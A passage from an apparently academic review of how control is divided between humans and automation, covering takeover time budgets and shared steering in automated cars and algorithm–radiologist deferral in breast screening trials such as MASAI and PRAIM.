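A short takeover time shows only that the driver responded quickly. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds to take over decided faster than those with seven but generally drove worse. They checked their mirrors less and braked more, and three of the 15 made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The next lane was empty in the simulation, but in both groups most of the drivers who moved into it did so without first looking over their shoulder.

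Both groups also handled the car much more roughly than people who had been driving all along. Their peak acceleration, which includes braking and swerving, averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds and 5.7 m/s² with seven, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² for manual drivers facing the same deadlines. The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The evidence that returning from another task impairs driving is therefore stronger than the evidence that two extra seconds help. The groups were small, with 13 to 15 drivers in each automated group and five to eight in each manual group.

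*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which pools 51 studies, also links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies tend to make drivers' responses both hurried and dangerous, so the quick reactions do not necessarily cause the crashes. Heavier traffic was associated with shorter takeover times in the 51 studies, but Zhang and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that other vehicles made drivers slower to take over.

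Researchers have no agreed measure of a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in the literature, some of which conflict. For example, braking hard improves "minimum time to collision" by keeping the car further from the obstacle, but it is unpleasant for the people inside and risky for a car close behind.

### Choosing a time budget

If the time budget is too short, drivers overreact or run out of time. If it is too long, they may see no reason for the request to take over and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that outcomes follow an upside-down U as the budget grows, improving quickly at first and then declining slowly. They offer this as a qualitative relationship for others to test and give no measured curve. The evidence for the decline is also weaker and mostly concerns inefficiency, irritation and loss of attention, whereas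 too short a budget can lead directly to a collision.

Researchers have not agreed on the best time budget. Recommendations from the experiments in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experiments used different speeds, tasks and definitions of success. One study in which participants tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds recommended 10, while older drivers in another preferred 45 seconds to 15. Seven seconds, the usual choice in research, suited cars travelling at 100 to 130 km/h in one experiment but seemed too long at 80 km/h.

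Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget instead:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car would estimate how long this driver will need to take over in this situation, then add a margin for carrying out the manoeuvre. It could base the estimate on the traffic, whether the driver's hands and feet are near the controls, and where the driver is looking. In the experiments the review compares, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after that, so most of a sufficient budget is time for driving after the driver has reacted.

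The same researchers explored the idea in a simulator study, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Each of the 57 participants took over nine times at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. They always had seven seconds to avoid a crash ahead, and all of them did. In heavier traffic they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Drivers performed best when five to six seconds remained after their first deliberate input.

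However, nobody assigned those buffers. Every driver had seven seconds, so the ones with five or six left over were those who had reacted within one or two. They may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled, and giving a slower driver the same buffer might not have the same effect. This pattern is compatible with the finding that quick reactions go with poor takeovers, because that finding comes from comparing different experiments, where a quick reaction is often a sign of an emergency. When all drivers have the same deadline, reacting quickly leaves more time to steer.

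After each takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than seven seconds. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of under three seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Oddly, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, would get only 8.40.

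The rule matched the drivers' stated preferences better than the fixed budget did, reducing the average error by 13 per cent. This is a weak test, because people who want more than seven seconds will prefer almost any rule that gives them more, including a fixed nine seconds. No driver in the experiment was given an adaptive budget, so the results cannot show whether adaptive budgets make takeovers safer.

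In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) varied the time budget between 4, 8 and 12 seconds for 37 participants on simulated rural and urban roads. A companion study with 29 participants compared warnings on the windscreen with those on a display beside the steering wheel. The researchers suggest a longer budget and a windscreen display for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and a shorter budget and the lower display for hazards in simple ones. They measured reaction time up to the press of a button on the steering wheel, so their results are not directly comparable with times measured to the first steering or braking input.

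In any of these schemes, the car can give the driver more time only if it identifies the limit early enough. With a map, it can warn the driver a minute before a motorway exit. But if the car is travelling at 130 km/h and its sensors first detect an obstacle 150 metres ahead, it cannot give ten seconds' notice, however accurate its predictions about the driver are.

### When nobody responds

An illustrative calculation shows why even a generous budget is not enough. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of slow responses. The shape is realistic, since researchers consistently find such a tail, but the numbers here are invented. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the spread, sigma, be 0.6. The time within which a given share of drivers has responded is then

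time = 2.5 × e^(0.6 × *z*)

where *z* is the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. For 95 per cent of drivers, *z* is 1.645 and the time is about 6.7 seconds. For 99 per cent, *z* is 2.326 and the time is about 10.1 seconds. The mean is only 3.0 seconds, so a designer who looked at the mean alone might think ten seconds ample.

With ten seconds, about one driver in a hundred would still not have steered or braked. If a fleet of cars made 100,000 requests a day, that would be about 1,000 drivers. Doubling the time budget to 20 seconds would cut the number to about 26. The real numbers may well be higher, because this curve is based on the assumption that everyone responds eventually, and a driver who has fainted will not. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average takeover times reported in studies leave out people who never reacted, and they caution against using those averages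 to set a safe time budget.

The car therefore needs a way to stop without the driver. The United Nations regulation requires the car to aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except briefly as a warning or after a severe failure. The sequence below assumes that the car holds 130 km/h until the ten seconds are up and then brakes steadily at that limit.

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered |
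|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The warning starts and the built-in entertainment screens stop | 0 m |
| 4 s | By now the warning must have escalated and include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s | The minimal risk manoeuvre may begin | 361 m |
| About 19 s | The car comes to a stop | About 524 m |

A car driving in this way would have to call the driver back more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. The driver can still take over at any point in the manoeuvre, even if they respond late, after 12 seconds.

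Under the regulation, the car should also stop in the place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances, which might be the hard shoulder or an emergency bay. A system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. A slower one may stop in its own lane with its hazard lights flashing, which is less alarming in a traffic jam than on an open motorway. Even a faster system may have to stop in its lane if the traffic leaves no gap or the fault affects its steering. The car then stays there until someone moves it manually, and the driver cannot switch automated driving on again without restarting the engine.

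## Driving together: shared steering and agreed manoeuvres

When a car relies on takeover requests, the driver has nothing to do until the alert sounds, then has to take over all the driving within seconds. The change is less abrupt if the driver and the machine both steer all the time, or if the machine steers and the driver approves each lane change. Both arrangements keep the driver involved, but designers have to decide what the car does when the driver's steering conflicts with the machine's plan.

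### Blending two steering commands

The simplest way to share steering is to take a weighted average of two commands:

u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_m

Here u is the steering angle the car applies, u_h is the angle the human driver commands and u_m is the angle the machine commands. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the driver's share. At 1 the driver steers alone, and at 0 the machine does. Let positive angles mean left. If the driver steers 4° to the left, the machine's command is 2° to the right and α is 0.7, then

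u = 0.7 × 4° + 0.3 × (−2°) = 2.8° − 0.6° = +2.2°

The car turns left, but only a little more than half as far as the driver intended.

Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* that a car can apply this rule literally only if it has steer-by-wire, with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. A computer combines the driver's input with its own command and turns the road wheels, so the machine has the final authority.

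The driver's share can vary from moment to moment, depending on the driver's state and effort, or on the time left before the car crosses a lane marking or hits something. Marcano and colleagues compare this to a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle, stepping in more firmly if the child wobbles. Suppose α falls from 0.7 to 0.2 as the car nears a barrier on its left. The same two commands now give 0.8° − 1.6° = −0.8°, and the car turns right although the driver is still steering left. The engineers who decided how α should change therefore hold much of the authority.

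Blending can also fail when both commands are sensible. Suppose a crate has fallen onto the road, with room to pass on either side. The driver commands 5° left and the machine 5° right. With equal shares the result is zero, and the car drives straight into the crate. With α at 0.7 the car turns 2° left, which may not be enough to miss it. Averaging works when the driver and the machine are aiming for the same gap and differ only in how sharply to steer.

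Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, warn that "taking the middle" could be fatal when the driver and the machine disagree about whether to go left or right. They propose arbitration, a structured negotiation to settle on one course of action in time to carry it out. The car can safely combine their steering only after they have settled on a side.

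### Feeling the machine through the steering wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, which stays linked to the road wheels. The driver feels the motor's push, can go along with it or push back, and can override the motor by pushing hard enough.

On a bend that needs 3 newton-metres of turning force, for example, the motor might supply 2 and the driver 1. If the driver wants to keep further from a lorry in the next lane, the motor pulls back towards the centre of the lane and the driver has to overcome it. Equal and opposite forces would still hold the wheel straight, but the driver would feel the resistance at once and could push harder. With a purely electronic blend, the driver might notice a conflict only when the car did not go where they had steered it.

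The motor can also act passively by stiffening the wheel, as in soft protection. A flight instructor does something similar by holding the controls firmly when a student makes a doubtful move.

A driver who constantly had to steer against a motor would get tired and might reasonably switch it off. Marcano and colleagues found that systems had fewer conflicts with the driver over steering when their software included a model of how the driver steers. The software can then allow for what the driver is about to do, whereas a simpler system would pull towards the centre of the lane regardless.

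### The horse and the rider

H-mode, a design for sharing control of a car, takes its name from the horse. Frank Flemisch introduced the comparison in 2003, in joint work between NASA and the German Aerospace Center. A rider and a horse feel each other's movements through the reins, and the rider can direct each step or let the horse find its own way. The prototype that Baltzer and colleagues describe has three modes:

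- **Tight rein:** the driver steers and the machine helps, for instance by supplying 30 per cent of the steering angle.
- **Loose rein:** the machine steers and controls the speed, while the driver chooses the manoeuvres.
- **Secured rein:** the driver lets go and the machine does everything, but only on specially certified stretches of road.

The prototype has a stick instead of a steering wheel, and the stick measures how firmly the driver grips it. A tight grip selects tight rein, a looser grip selects loose rein, and letting go selects secured rein if the road allows it. The driver can also press a button.

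Four pieces of software manage the sharing. The mode selection and arbitration unit determines how much of the driving each side does. The manoeuvre selection and arbitration unit lists the possible manoeuvres, scores their advantages and drawbacks, and suggests the best. The trajectory adaption and arbitration unit adjusts details such as the car's position in its lane or distance from the car in front. The "coupling valve" then combines the driver's input and the machine's into one command. In loose rein, pushing the stick to the left means "change to the left lane", and a windscreen display shows the path the software has inferred so that the driver can correct a misreading.

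A change of mode takes place in stages. When the driver relaxes their grip to move from tight to loose rein, a faint arrow appears on a screen, pointing from the old mode to the new one, and the stick begins to vibrate slowly. A second arrow follows and the vibration quickens, until a short burst marks the end of the change. Either the driver or the machine can abort the change before then, and the arrows reverse and fade. If a driver presses the button for tight rein without touching the stick, the software displays a warning and holds the request, because otherwise nobody would be steering. In normal driving, the machine starts a change only when conditions exceed its abilities, and only towards more manual control.

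Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried the prototype in a motorway simulator. They rated loose rein the most comfortable, with an average of 6.1 on a seven-point scale, and said it felt safer than tight rein and more engaging than secured rein. Their average rating for whether they had generally known which mode they were in was 5.35, but the standard deviation was 1.93, so some were probably unsure. A driver who mistakes loose rein for secured rein might stop choosing manoeuvres when the system still depends on the driver to choose them. The ratings don't measure whether H-mode prevents crashes or works better than an ordinary takeover request.

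H-mode does not specify how hard a car should press a driver who turns down a proposal. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human-Machine Interaction Design for Negotiation in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shan (2021) proposes two styles of spoken message. If safety is at stake, the car makes its request twice, in a commanding tone that stresses the consequences. If only comfort is at stake, it makes one friendly request and mentions the benefit. Shan bases this on interviews in which most people wanted some autonomy, but only once safety was secured. Shan also suggests rewarding drivers who follow the recommendations, for example with parking discounts. Discounts may well increase compliance, but drivers may then take the wheel to save on parking without having judged that they are ready to drive.

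### A gradual return of the steering

Shared steering can also be a temporary stage in an ordinary handover. Lv, Li and colleagues, in *Human–Machine Collaboration for Automated Driving Using an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, tested this with 26 people in a real car. The car drove itself around a closed test area at 36 km/h while the participants read the news on a phone. It then signalled them to take over the steering, on a bend or during a lane change. Each person did both tasks with each of two handover methods.

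In the comparison method, the car's steering force faded out at a fixed rate once the driver held the wheel firmly. In the new method, the car estimated how ready the driver was from the stiffness of their arm muscles and their attention, as tracked by a monitoring system. It limited the driver's share of the steering to 30 per cent if both were low, 60 per cent if one was low, and 90 and then 100 per cent if both were high. Meanwhile, a motor guided the steering wheel, firmly at first and later with only slight corrections.

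The average takeover time fell from 8.0 to 4.4 seconds on the bend and from 7.9 to 4.4 seconds in the lane change. These times run until the steering has settled, so they are longer than times to the first deliberate input. The paper gives the reduction on the bend as 51.25 per cent, but its averages imply 45 per cent. Drivers also steered more consistently.

The conditions were favourable. The participants knew that the wheel would guide them and had been told to take over as soon as possible. The car controlled its own speed throughout, and there were no emergencies. A motor that steadies the wheel will also make the steering settle sooner, so some of the improvement may come from the motor rather than from the driver recovering faster.

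The equations behind the method also separate control from authority in an unexpected way. Let T_ref be the steering force the computer calculates for its planned path, T_H the driver's force and T_hpt the motor's guidance. The automation supplies whatever is missing:

T_A = T_ref − T_H − T_hpt

The total force on the car's steering, T_H + T_A + T_hpt, equals T_ref because the driver's force cancels out. According to these equations, the driver takes on more and more of the steering effort during the handover, but the car keeps following the computer's path until the handover is complete. This protects a driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the scene, but it would also counteract a driver steering around a pothole that the sensors had missed.

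### BMW Symbiotic Drive

BMW sells a form of shared control for assisted driving under the name Symbiotic Drive. BMW says the driver can lightly steer, brake or accelerate without switching the assistance off. According to BMW Group's *Symbiotic Drive*, the car infers the driver's intention from their steering and gaze, adapts, and then resumes its assistance.

The electric iX3 is BMW's first model with "cooperative braking". If the driver brakes gently, the car slows down and then accelerates back to the speed the driver had set. This is convenient in city traffic, but a driver who slows down because children are playing near the kerb has to remember that the car will speed up again, and keep braking or switch the assistance off if the children are still there. In a car where the brake pedal cancels cruise control, the car does not speed up again until the driver decides that it should.

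The iX3 can also change lanes with the driver's agreement. BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic* (2025) announced the car's approval under UN Regulation 171 in October 2025. When the car is following a route and nears a motorway junction or exit, it suggests a lane change, and the driver confirms by glancing in the wing mirror. The glance is a good signal because careful drivers already check that mirror before changing lanes. But people also look in mirrors out of habit, and an eye-tracking camera cannot detect whether the driver noticed a motorcycle coming up behind, so the car must still check the lane itself.

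BMW's hands-free motorway system will reach its twenty-first country by the end of 2026, according to Boeriu (2026) in *BMW Hands-Free Driving Expands To 21 Countries And 360,000 Kilometers*. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities* that BMW plans to add help with turns, intersections and roundabouts in cities in 2027. Drivers have much less time to consider a suggestion at a roundabout than before a motorway exit.

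### Who may start a manoeuvre

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for such lane changes. It defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or original direction, and distinguishes three ways to start one.

| Type of manoeuvre | What the driver does | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it, without a prompt from the system | The car stays in its lane |
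| Driver-confirmed | Agrees to the system's proposal | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | Receives enough notice to react | The car goes ahead |

For a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system must have a justifiable reason for its proposal, display it visually and allow enough time for an answer. Even if the driver agrees, the car must not start the manoeuvre if, for example, the target lane is blocked or the reason for the manoeuvre has disappeared. The system must not start any manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention. The driver must be able to override the system at any time.

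The move from driver-confirmed to system-initiated manoeuvres corresponds to the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system no longer waits for approval but acts unless the driver objects. The driver remains responsible, and so may have to answer for a lane change that they neither proposed nor approved. The regulation requires system-initiated manoeuvres to be designed to follow national traffic rules, but states that full compliance may not be achievable because those rules vary so much. It relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate.

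The original version of UN R171, in force since September 2024, mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left the detailed requirements blank. A later supplement deleted the references to these manoeuvres to prevent misreading, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) records that the first series of amendments provided for them and allowed systems to skip requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel. Since 26 September 2025, these amendments have bound the countries that apply the regulation, according to the United Nations' formal notice (2025).

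A second series extends system-initiated manoeuvres beyond motorways. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) show that Norway had reservations about the draft that January. Its representative welcomed better monitoring of drivers but warned that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. The warning seems justified, because a driver whose car steers, picks its own lanes and needs no hands on the wheel has little left to do except supervise, yet the system still has to meet only the rules for assisted driving.

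### Taking control without consent

Even a system-initiated lane change gives the driver notice and a chance to object, but Inagaki (2011) argues in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that a machine should sometimes act without giving either. He divides drivers' mistakes into failures to do something necessary, such as braking, and actions that are wrong in the circumstances, such as pulling into an occupied lane. In his view, the car should first help the driver see the danger, then warn them. If the driver doesn't respond, or there is hardly any time left, it should brake for the driver or block the lane change.

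A driver may be too distracted or too slow to respond to a warning, as in Inagaki and Sheridan's braking example, or may dismiss it for a plausible but wrong reason. Inagaki concedes that having the machine take over is not fully compatible with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. A warning is compatible because it leaves the driver in charge.

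In 2011, Japanese regulators accepted automatic braking to make a collision less severe but not to avoid it, because they feared that drivers would stop paying attention. Inagaki doubted that they would. Someone who relies on cruise control gains time to relax or work out the route, but emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so a driver gains nothing from relying on it and would have no time to step in if it failed. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, and a driver might still look at a phone more often in the belief that the brakes will make up for any lapse.

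Automatic braking has since become much less controversial, and every car approved under Regulation 171 must have it. Three objections still limit how much more a machine should do.

False alarms, which Inagaki and Sheridan also considered, set a threshold for acting. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and the driver will not deal with it, *B* the harm that intervening would then prevent, and *C* the harm that a needless intervention would cause. On average, intervening does more good than harm if

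*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If needless braking does a tenth as much harm as the crash it is meant to prevent, the system should brake once *p* exceeds about 9 per cent. If a needless swerve is as harmful as the crash, the system should swerve only once *p* exceeds 50 per cent. These ratios are invented, but they show why a designer might let a car brake on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before it swerves.

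A sudden intervention can also startle the driver, who may fight the wheel without knowing why it has moved. The H-mode prototype is designed to prevent this by intervening gradually. As the car approaches an obstacle, the driver feels ticks in the stick, then vibration, then a growing force away from the danger. The machine cuts the driver out only after these warnings, and it restores control as the driver steers back towards the safe path. Baltzer and colleagues acknowledge that the timing is delicate, since people learn to ignore a system that reacts too early, and one that reacts too late cannot prevent the crash. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, there is no time for gradual warnings.

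The last objection is about responsibility. If a car blocks a driver's swerve and then hits something, the driver had no authority over the outcome, yet traffic law has generally treated the driver as being in charge. Soft protection reduces this mismatch because the driver can still overpower the system. Drivers sometimes prefer that design, according to Inagaki, although it will not stop every mistake.

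### When sharing beats trading

Shared control suits roads where the machine is useful but not dependable enough to drive alone. The driver has to pay attention there anyway, and with their hands on the wheel they can notice and correct an error before it grows. Shared control also suits decisions that are a matter of degree, such as how far to keep from the edge of the lane.

On a quiet motorway that the machine can handle alone, trading control is usually better than sharing it. Sharing the steering would add little safety and would remove the main attraction of Level 3, that the driver can do something else. Sharing also doesn't help if the driver has fainted or has no time to respond. And if the driver and the machine want to steer in opposite directions, one has to give way before their steering can be blended.

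Few researchers have compared shared and traded control in the same experiment, so there is little direct evidence to test this division. Marcano and colleagues found that most trials of shared steering with real drivers took place in simulators and only a few in real vehicles. Participants in the H-mode study spent two hours on it, including questionnaires, and those in the test-area experiment drove each task once with each method. Neither study can show how people behave after a year, when they may have learned to work with the system or stopped paying attention to it. BMW's iX3 could provide evidence about long-term use, but it received approval only in October 2025.

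Regulators also have little evidence. At the January 2026 meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions of Regulation 171 before amending it again, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. The chair said safety data from any country would be welcome.

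## Dividing diagnostic cases between algorithm and clinician

A screening service can divide whole cases between an algorithm and radiologists instead of blending their judgements, as shared steering does. Most of the good evidence on how to divide them comes from breast screening in Europe, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes about twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

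### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What the algorithm does | What the radiologists do |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Takes the place of one of the two radiologists | One reads every case, and a meeting of radiologists settles the doubtful ones |
| Triage | Scores each case for risk | One reads each lower-risk case, and two read each high-risk case |
| Safety net | Issues an alert if a radiologist passes a highly suspicious case as normal | Two read every case, and either may reject an alert |
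| Sole reader | Clears low-risk cases alone | They read only the remaining cases |

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested the algorithm as a second reader. One radiologist and the algorithm found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and 4 per cent fewer women were called back for more tests, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The radiologists read without seeing the algorithm's results. A high score from the algorithm could send a case to the radiologists' meeting, but only the meeting could recall the woman. ScreenTrustCAD also tested the algorithm as a third reader alongside two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that this did better than ordinary double reading, though it saves no readings.

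In the first three arrangements, at least one person looks at every image and people decide whom to recall. A woman can get a normal result without anyone looking at her mammogram only when the algorithm is the sole reader. Autonomous retinal screening already works this way.

### When the algorithm should decide

In principle, one rule covers all these arrangements. For a given case, let *A* be the expected cost of the algorithm's errors, *C* the expected cost of the clinician's errors and *T* the cost of the clinician's time. The algorithm should decide the case only if

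*A* < *C* + *T*

Suppose a wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 100 points and using a clinician's time carries a penalty of 3. If the algorithm has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the clinician 4 per cent, the expected penalties are 10 and 7, so the clinician should take the case. If both have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected penalties are 1 and 4, so the algorithm should decide. If the algorithm has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong and the clinician 40 per cent, the expected penalties are 30 and 43, so the algorithm should still decide, even though it is very unsure. In cancer screening, a missed tumour usually does far more harm than a needless recall, so someone has to set a penalty for each before anyone can apply the rule.

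Older methods, known as rejection learning, ignored *C* and gave the algorithm a fixed penalty for passing on a case, so it passed on cases where its confidence was low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the expected loss of the person who would decide instead, and called the result learning to defer. In the paper's example, an algorithm might be bad at detecting melanoma without pigment, so rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patients are better off with the algorithm's prediction. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are more biased against one group of patients than the algorithm's are, the algorithm should defer less often for that group. Madras and colleagues also proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the human is equally reliable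 on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this into a form that suits modern neural networks. They train a classifier, which makes the diagnosis, together with a "rejector", which decides who makes it. If all errors cost the same and time is free, the best rejector defers when

max P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the case, *Y* the true diagnosis and *M* the expert's answer. The left side is the chance that the most probable diagnosis *y* is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is. The calculation can also include a charge for the expert's time. During training, "defer" is a possible answer alongside the diagnoses, and it is rewarded whenever the expert was right about that case.

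Training the classifier and the rejector together helps when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of patients, the first of which the expert classifies perfectly. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. With joint training, the rejector can send the first group to the expert, so the classifier only has to fit the second.

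### Why deferral needs a record of clinicians' errors

To estimate *C*, developers need the image, the true diagnosis and a clinician's decision for each past case. Screening archives seldom hold all three in a usable form. Establishing the true diagnosis may take a biopsy or years of follow-up. The clinician's opinion is informative only if it was independent, but in the part of Sweden where Lång and colleagues work, the second radiologist normally sees the first one's assessment. After launch, clinicians produce no new decisions on the cases the algorithm decides alone, so nobody can check whether the estimate of *C* still holds.

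Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because human errors follow common patterns. This makes the data easier to collect, but the decisions of an average radiologist may not predict well those of the one on duty. The early experiments don't show how much this matters. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used artificial experts for their chest X-ray test.

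The best-known medical version is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research. CoDoC works on top of an existing diagnostic algorithm and learns from past cases which of the algorithm's scores are more reliable than clinicians' judgement. It passes the other cases to clinicians. Compared with double reading in a British breast-screening programme, it reduced false positives by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. However, Google DeepMind described the setting as "hypothetical". No patient's care depended on CoDoC's choices, so the result does not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases it passed on.

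Research in 2025 and 2026 has largely extended the mathematics from one expert to several. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the cost of consulting many experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who change over time, as the radiologists on duty do from shift to shift. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites 2025 work on missing expert opinions and on controlling each expert's workload. Hospitals would face these problems, but the papers are theoretical work, not clinical trials. The large breast-screening studies used a simpler method, in which fixed cut-offs on the algorithm's score determine what happens to a case, whoever is reading that day.

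### MASAI: one reader or two

The best evidence on triage comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the program Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists turned on after first looking at the mammogram without them. It gave the riskiest 1 per cent an extra flag, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

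Radiologists could see the scores from the start. Some designs hide them to limit automation bias, but Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew cancer was unlikely, and to look harder if they knew it was likely.

The table combines whole-trial results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, with the follow-up from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

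| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers per 1,000 women than radiologists working without AI, did 44 per cent fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women.

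Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they show whether less human reading means more tumours are missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its target, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and a 12 per cent reduction. This is correct as a count, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

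Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI (338 of 420, or 80.5 per cent) than without (262 of 355, or 73.8 per cent). But any method that finds more tumours scores higher on this measure, even if some of those tumours would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others may be cancers that ordinary screening would have caught at the next round, which would be a real benefit, but some may be overdiagnosis. The details are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. However, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that the trial's analyses were not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

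Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The program failed to score 306 of them.

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The table includes only cancers that a radiologist found, and a single reader may have missed others, so it does not show that the mammograms in the first row can go unread. In earlier studies, the same version of the program gave a score of 10 to only 45 per cent of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer.

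The radiologists also used information that the program lacked. Of the 440 women they recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 were recalled because they had reported a symptom, such as a lump. In the theory of deferral, such private knowledge is a reason to consult a clinician. The radiologists did not always follow the program's warnings either. In the full trial, they recalled only 39 per cent of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite their instructions.

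MASAI tested triage together with the scores and marks, so it can't separate their effects. The marks could have improved detection while the reduction in double reading slightly harmed it. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of scanner and one AI program, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and a way to save work, provided that each screening programme validates it locally, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

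### PRAIM: a tag for normal cases and a safety net

The German study PRAIM was much larger but not randomised. Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software, Vara MG, sorted cases into three groups. It tagged the least suspicious as normal and left the uncertain ones unmarked. For the most suspicious, it activated a safety net that appeared only if a radiologist judged the mammogram normal, showing the suspicious area and prompting the radiologist to reconsider.

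This order lets the radiologist form an independent opinion first. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object that most decision-support tools give clinicians ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. This objection applies less to the safety net than to the normal tag, which radiologists saw in their worklist before they opened the image.

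Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net produced the following sequence:

- 3,959 mammograms were suspicious enough to trigger it.
- Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these normal, and so saw the alert.
- They changed their assessment in 1,077 cases.
- 541 of those women came back for tests, and 204 had cancer.

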